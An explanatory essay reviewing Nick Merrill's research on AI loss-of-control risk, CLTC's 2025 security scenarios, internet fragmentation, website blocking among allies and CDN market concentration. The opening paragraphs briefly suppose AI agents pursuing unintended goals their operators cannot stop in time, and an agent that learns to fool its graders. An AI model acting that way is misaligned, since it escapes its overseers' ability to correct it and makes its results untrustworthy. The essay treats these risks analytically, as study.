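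The strongest case for studying loss of control requires only a system that can act by itself, has real permissions, and pursues a goal in a way its operators didn't intend and can't stop in time. The system doesn't have to hate people. The algorithms Merrill described in 2021 mostly scored or sorted people. AI agents can now write and run code and use websites on a person's behalf, so a mistaken goal can lead directly to a harmful action. Like the abusers Freed described, such an agent would already be logged in, so defenses that look for intruders would do little to stop it.

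Merrill later gave another reason to start early. In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, Merrill and Weber (2025) concluded that technologies such as AI advance in sudden steps, citing how quickly generative AI had changed expectations since 2022. If they are right, researchers who wait for an obvious loss of control before studying it may have very little time to study it.

Biased algorithms still matter. Their harm is better documented, though losing control of a powerful system could do much greater harm that is impossible to reverse. The problems also overlap, since a hiring program that copies its managers' prejudice and an agent that learns to fool its graders have both picked up unwanted behavior in training. Merrill observed that finding such failures was nobody's job, which is a good reason to train many more people to test AI systems but a weaker reason to move people from one problem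 to the other.

### Grading the scenarios for 2025

Merrill and Weber's article was a review of four scenarios for 2025 that CLTC had developed in 2018 with CNA's Institute for Public Research. Weber is the Berkeley professor who had earlier presented the center's first set. The four were:

- "Quantum leap": Governments try to limit the spread of quantum computing and fail, and the technology reaches many countries and criminal networks.
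- "The new wiggle room": Precise data removes the small uncertainties that make social life easier, so people adopt several fluid digital identities.
- "Barlow's revenge": After catastrophic security failures, some governments hand control of the internet to large technology companies, while others make it an instrument of the state.
- "Trust us": Companies turn security over to SafetyNet, an AI network that detects intrusions and patches flaws in real time, at the cost of constant monitoring.

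Merrill and Weber credited the scenarios with anticipating sudden technological change. They also credited them with predicting that governments would treat advanced technologies as national assets, citing evidence such as US export controls and support for semiconductor manufacturing. They thought they had underestimated how far governments and companies would merge their capabilities, as when OpenAI, a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, partnered with defense agencies. They had also expected conflict over digital identity but underestimated how much synthetic media would make people doubt even video evidence.

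Merrill and Weber were harder on themselves about ransomware, calling it an "ironic and unacceptable miss." Ransomware grew more because of a new business model than because of better technology. Developers began providing it as a service, so criminals no longer needed to write their own. Merrill and Weber said they had focused too much on technologies and too little on economic incentives. Adversary Personas should help prevent this kind of mistake, since players have to ask what adversaries need and what they can get. The other miss was that researchers moving between companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took valuable knowledge with them.

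The two were grading their own center's work, sometimes generously. "Technology will advance in jumps" is a broad prediction that many events could confirm. The quantum scenario was much more specific, with a failed treaty regime and criminals who had the technology, but they gave it credit mainly because quantum computing had moved faster than expected. They also listed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets in through a trusted supplier, among the things they "couldn't have seen", a description that fits the pandemic better. In 2017, the year before the scenarios, the NotPetya malware had spread around the world after attackers compromised an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

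Counting correct predictions may also be the wrong way to judge the scenarios, since the center wrote them to help people make decisions. The best evidence that they helped would be an organization that prepared differently because of them, but Merrill and Weber didn't name one.

SafetyNet, the scenario most directly about AI and security, combines finding flaws with fixing them, two jobs that are usually separate. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a repair, check that the repair doesn't break anything else, and get customers to install it. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and people can fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 every week, and attackers with similar tools can look for the same flaws. SafetyNet avoids this backlog by patching everything immediately, but a company must let an AI system change its software without waiting for a person to check the work.

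Merrill and Weber raised that question more generally when they named three tensions to watch before 2030. The first was between national control of technology and the need for systems to work together across borders. The second was between transparency and performance, because algorithms that nobody can explain may work better but are harder to hold accountable. The third was between human judgment and automation, including who should decide when the two conflict in protecting critical infrastructure.

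That is the closest the article comes to discussing loss of control of AI. Merrill did not discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, in the article or the 2021 interview. Apart from the Terminator remark, he did not mention the risk that AI could cause human extinction in either one.

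## What did his research find about who controls the internet?

When Merrill measured the internet, he found signs of both the corporate and the state control imagined in "Barlow's revenge". Governments were fragmenting the internet by blocking sites and writing their own rules, and a few mostly American organizations had come to run the parts that everyone shares.

Merrill thought American dominance helped explain the internet's fragmentation. In *Fragmentation & centralization*, his 2023 slides for internet engineers, he said countries were responding to a US-controlled internet rather than a global one.

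### What happens when someone opens a website

The computer scientist David Clark had mapped the internet's "control points", places where one actor can decide whether a step succeeds. In *This internet, on the ground*, Merrill (2021) adapted Clark's map to ask who could stop a page from loading. Suppose a woman in Ghana opens a news site whose address ends in .com.

1. Her internet provider carries the request. It can refuse, perhaps on government orders, but that affects only its own customers.
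2. Her browser looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system, which works like a phone book. An organization called a registry keeps the list of names ending in .com. If a court makes it hand over a name, the lookup fails or leads elsewhere for everyone in the world.
3. The address often belongs to a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand between websites and users, storing copies of pages and filtering traffic. The CDN can send her the page, make her prove she is human, or turn her away.
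4. Her browser checks the site's certificate, which vouches for its identity. The authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, in which case she sees a warning instead of the news.
5. If the CDN has no copy of the page, it asks the company that hosts the site. A host can drop a site, but the site can usually find another host.
6. The page loads fonts, images and code, some of them from other CDNs. One missing piece can break it.

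Merrill worried most about domain names, certificates and content delivery networks (CDNs), because a block at any of these points can take effect worldwide. In 2021 he reported that 66.3 percent of the world's websites used a domain ending, such as .com, whose registry was based in the United States. Among the fifty most popular sites, the share was 80 percent. US companies had 97.6 percent of the CDN market.

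The US government had already used this power. An immigration enforcement program called Operation In Our Sites had seized 1.2 million websites, mostly over copyright. In June 2021 the government seized an Iranian news site that it accused of spreading disinformation.

In a 2021 article, reprinted by The Next Web as *How political beef threatens to destabilize and fragment the internet*, Merrill wrote that US companies, nonprofits and agencies could block 96 percent of content "in some capacity." That figure is better read as an upper limit, because it combines many organizations that would rarely act together, and some of them would fight a government order in court. A site that loses its .com name also still exists, and can return under a domain ending that a foreign registry controls.

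### How different is the internet from one country to another?

The lab's fragmentation dataset compared countries across several layers of the internet, each relying on the one below. In his 2020 Techdirt article, Merrill explained that countries can diverge at any layer. Russia requires companies to store data about Russians in Russia. Poorer countries may be slower to adopt IPv6, the newer system of numerical addresses, as the old addresses run out. Private companies sometimes cause these differences. As of 2018, about a third of major US news sources blocked visitors from Europe to avoid the European Union's privacy law.

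The article says the dataset covers four layers, but then gives results for five. Most likely, the model has five layers and the dataset has measurements for four, since the results concern data laws, browsing habits, interference with traffic, and infrastructure. A table that Merrill and Steve Weber published later that year also has five layers.

Norway resembled Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. All had similar infrastructure, similar levels of interference with traffic, and browsing habits that differed from the global pattern in similar ways. Norwegians and Saudis may both spend a lot of time on local sites, for example, without visiting the same ones. Merrill left open how to interpret the similarities.

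China had more data storage laws, more distinctive browsing and much more network interference than any of the seven countries the lab analyzed from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas infrastructure investment. Some reports had claimed that countries in the program were copying China's internet. The finding counts against the claim that these seven already had a Chinese-style internet, but it can't show whether they were moving toward one. The article gives no scores to show how large the differences were.

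Not everyone agrees that the internet is fragmenting. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that attempts to break the internet's technical compatibility have consistently failed because of network effects, meaning that a network is worth more to each user when more people join. Merrill mostly measures what people can reach, so his findings and the article's argument could both be right. A Chinese computer and an American one can use the same protocols even if the Chinese one can't load Google.

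Merrill came to find the word "fragmentation" too narrow, and in *From Fragmentation to Liberation* (2021) he proposed "internet conflict" instead. He argued that fragmentation means something only in the context of US control. In later work, Mailyn Fidler similarly argues that states now use fragmentation to project power outward more than to protect their own borders, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Much of the control is still domestic, though. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Russia blocks or restricts WhatsApp and YouTube, and that India leads the world in shutting down the internet during protests and elections.

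### Do allies block the same websites?

Merrill and Weber studied whether countries that block similar websites also tend to be allies. The journal First Monday published their paper, *Website Blocking as a Proxy of Policy Alignment*, in 2021.

Merrill and Weber used data from ICLab, a project that requests a fixed list of web pages from devices in many countries and records which ones fail to load. They combined 12 rounds of tests from January 2017 to September 2018. About 232,000 of the roughly 50.4 million requests, or 0.46 percent, looked blocked.

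They first counted the pages that each pair of countries both blocked, but most pairs had none in common. Counting whole sites helped only a little. So they used categories, such as gambling or news, from FortiGuard, a web filter for businesses, schools and homes, and calculated the share of each country's blocked sites in each category. They then compared countries' shares using cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have similar proportions.

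Suppose blocked sites fall into only two categories, gambling and news. If country A's blocked sites are 80 percent gambling and 20 percent news, and country B's are 60 and 40, their similarity is 94 percent. If country C's are 10 percent gambling and 90 percent news, its similarity to A is only 35 percent. In the real data, Turkey and Russia scored 76 percent, and India and South Korea scored 20 percent. The measure ignores how much a country blocks, so a country that blocks ten gambling sites gets the same result as one that blocks ten thousand.

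Merrill and Weber then compared pairs of countries inside four international groups with pairs that had only one member in the group. (ASEAN is an association of Southeast Asian states, and most members of the Commonwealth are former British territories.)

| Group | Average similarity inside the group | Average similarity with outsiders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.97 | 0.89 | Yes |
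| NATO | 0.97 | 0.90 | Yes |
| ASEAN | 0.82 | 0.76 | No |
| Commonwealth | 0.89 | 0.89 | No |

The Commonwealth result led them to doubt that shared history alone explained the others. That inference is reasonable, but the EU and NATO share most of their European members, so their results partly overlap. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test treats each of the 1,485 pairs formed by the study's 55 countries as separate evidence. Each country appears in 54 pairs, so one unusual country can affect dozens of them.

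Some of the blocking may not have been government policy. Merrill and Weber deliberately kept cases in which a website itself had probably turned visitors away, since those also make the internet different from place to place. But if a US newspaper rejects everyone in the EU, EU countries will look more alike even though their governments didn't block it. The data also showed 519 blocked sites in India and only 47 in China. That difference probably reflects which pages ICLab tested, or China's preference for censoring inside apps, more than how much each country censors.

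Merrill later made the result sound stronger. In the 2021 essay, he called similarities in blocking "strongly predictive" of a country's trading partners and military allies. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, he wrote that his research showed the rewards of an interoperable internet come in trade, military alliance and social freedoms. But the study tested EU membership, not how much countries trade. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether similar rules encourage trade, trade encourages similar rules, or wealthy democracies tend to have both. The paper's interpretation was more cautious, suggesting that blocking probably reflects and reinforces existing relationships.

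### Who runs the inside of the internet?

Merrill researched CDNs with Tejas Narechania, a Berkeley law professor who studies concentrated market power in technology industries, according to Scholars Strategy Network. Their 2023 Duke Law Journal Online article, *Inside the Internet*, challenged a long-held belief that companies compete vigorously to carry data through the internet's interior.

That belief came from an older picture of the internet, in which a request went from a local provider up to one of the largest networks, known as Tier 1, and then down to the provider at the other end. In this picture, several Tier 1 networks competed to carry anyone's data, whatever it contained. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, relied on it. In 2010 the FCC left the internet's interior out of its network neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers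 from favoring some content over others. In 2018 it called the market competitive and treated CDNs as one more alternative.

Merrill and Narechania argued that CDNs are in a different business from Tier 1 networks. A Tier 1 network is like a postal service, which takes a package from one address to another. A CDN is more like a logistics company that stores the goods, packs each order and arranges delivery. CDNs also defend their clients against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until real visitors can't get in. A client that needs all these services can't replace its CDN with a cheaper Tier 1 network, so competition among Tier 1 networks does little to restrain CDNs.

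The market-share figures came from measurements made with the Internet Society's support. Merrill and Narechania submitted them, along with a draft of the article, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, in *Comments of Nick Merrill & Tejas N. Narechania* (2023). They used the addresses on data arriving from the 15 million most popular websites to identify which company had delivered it. Only 23.6 percent of the sites used a CDN. Cloudflare had 75.6 percent of that market in February 2023, Fastly 7.7 percent, Amazon 5.9 percent and Akamai 5.3 percent.

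Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market split equally among ten companies would score 1,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000. Under the guidelines Merrill and Narechania used, any market above 2,500 was highly concentrated. The CDN market scored 5,846, and Cloudflare alone accounted for about 5,715 of that.

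These shares describe websites more than traffic, so a small blog can count as much as eBay. Akamai has 5.3 percent of the market by this measure but has claimed to deliver between 15 and 30 percent of all web traffic. The figures also leave out the private CDNs of companies such as Google and Netflix. When sites with no CDN are included, Cloudflare served about 18 percent of the sample. Concentration is more worrying among popular sites. Of the top 10,000, 99.9 percent used a CDN, and Cloudflare, Fastly and Amazon together had 95.6 percent of that market.

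The draft's striking claim that 76 percent of the traffic people consume bypasses the older networks goes further than its evidence. In the study it cites, 76 percent is the share of the internet that large cloud companies can reach without those networks. That figure doesn't show how much traffic takes those routes.

### One error, many broken websites

On June 8, 2021, an error at Fastly took down Reddit, CNN, Spotify and the British government's website, among many others. Fastly had only about 5 percent of the market at the time. Merrill and Narechania attributed the damage to the way websites depend on one another. A newspaper that has never hired Fastly may still use a font or page-building tool that Fastly delivers. If the font doesn't arrive, the whole page may fail.

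Cloudflare had a major outage of its own on November 18, 2025. A database change, not an attack, doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system used, and the software that read the file crashed. The crash kept people from reaching services including X and ChatGPT.

CDNs can also shut people out deliberately. In 2022 Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organizing harassment, only days after explaining why it would not. Merrill and Narechania thought dropping the forum was probably right, but objected to one company having the power to decide. Automatic filters troubled them more. If traffic from Ghana is more likely to be malicious and less likely to make money, a CDN has a reason to block more Ghanaians, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Cloudflare also made users of Tor, a browser that hides who is visiting a site, solve so many puzzles that Merrill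 and Narechania called the browser practically unusable.

They proposed two main reforms. The first would require CDNs to disclose where their infrastructure is, what it connects to and how they route traffic, so that officials could plan for disasters. The second, a "fair carriage" rule, would bar CDNs from discriminating by national origin and generally require them to give access to lawful content, with some leeway for security.

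Disclosure could help attackers, because a map that shows officials which data center to restore first also shows an enemy which one to hit. Sharing the map only with the government would reduce this risk, but the draft asks for public disclosure. A fair carriage rule might have forced Cloudflare to keep protecting Kiwi Farms if the forum's content was lawful, though Merrill and Narechania were glad to see Cloudflare drop it. They left such details for later, saying their main concern was who makes the rules.

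Narechania has continued this work with the computer scientist Scott Shenker in *How to Save the Internet* (2025). The article's reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, admits to starting every internet law course by "lying" to students and telling them that the network is still decentralized.

### Break it up, buy it or build another

Merrill's own proposals were more radical. He told Synack in 2021 that the government could break up the CDN market, and that there would be a great security reason to. But CDNs defend their clients partly by watching attacks on all of them, so a smaller company sees fewer attacks and may respond more slowly. In their FTC comments, Merrill and Narechania acknowledged this and suggested that companies share data or use federated learning, which trains a common model without pooling their raw data.

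Even a drastic breakup might not prevent large outages. If regulators had split Cloudflare into ten equal companies in 2023, each would have been about the size of Fastly. Since Fastly's error disrupted so much of the web, ten such companies could have smaller but more frequent failures. That would still be an improvement if the main fear is a single catastrophic attack.

Merrill also wanted to nationalize Cloudflare and guard it as carefully as a nuclear reactor. He doubted that the United States would ever do it, and thought Canada might be more interested. (Canada couldn't nationalize an American company, though it could build a CDN of its own.)

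This proposal conflicts with his worry about American control. In the same interview, he warned that a US order barring CDNs from serving Russian addresses would create a firewall around the whole country. If the government owned Cloudflare, it could give that order to its own employees. Merrill could reply that Cloudflare is already subject to US law, and that a public agency would at least have to answer to voters and respect the First Amendment. But he complained in his essay that people have no say over the control points that affect them, and the woman in Ghana would still have none because those voters would be American.

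By 2023 he and Narechania had suggested a milder version, a public CDN that would compete with private ones. Websites could choose it if they disliked Cloudflare's terms, and the government wouldn't own the dominant provider. It would still need a lot of money and data to match Cloudflare's defenses.

In "This internet, on the ground", Merrill imagined small internets in cities, which residents would govern themselves and connect to the global internet as they saw fit. His examples included a network that Havana residents had strung through the streets and NYC Mesh, whose volunteers put radio equipment on New York rooftops. Another was Guifi.net in Catalonia, which connected about 37,000 machines without a chief executive.

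These networks let people choose who connects them to the internet, but they don't remove the control points that worried him. Someone who uses NYC Mesh to open a bank's website still depends on the same registry, certificate authority and CDN as everyone else. A city could avoid those only by creating its own services, and few people would use only the city's services if they couldn't reach their bank or their friends abroad online.

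A colleague asked Merrill whether a small community could defend its own network. He answered that today's internet is so uniform that one flaw can affect everybody, while a variety of systems would limit the damage. Variety helps much less against a flood of traffic, the attack that made large CDNs so useful. A student worried that community networks in India could reinforce divisions of caste, race and religion. Merrill said he didn't know how to prevent that.

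The essay is also hard to reconcile with his Brookings article, which urged policymakers to prevent fragmentation and protect the global internet's interoperability. In the essay, he was no longer sure that this internet was worth saving. He wanted cities to connect to it selectively, as he said censoring governments do, but he saw a difference in that local networks would be voluntary and under popular control. That difference is real for residents who agree with the rules or can use another network, but a local majority could still block something that a minority needs.
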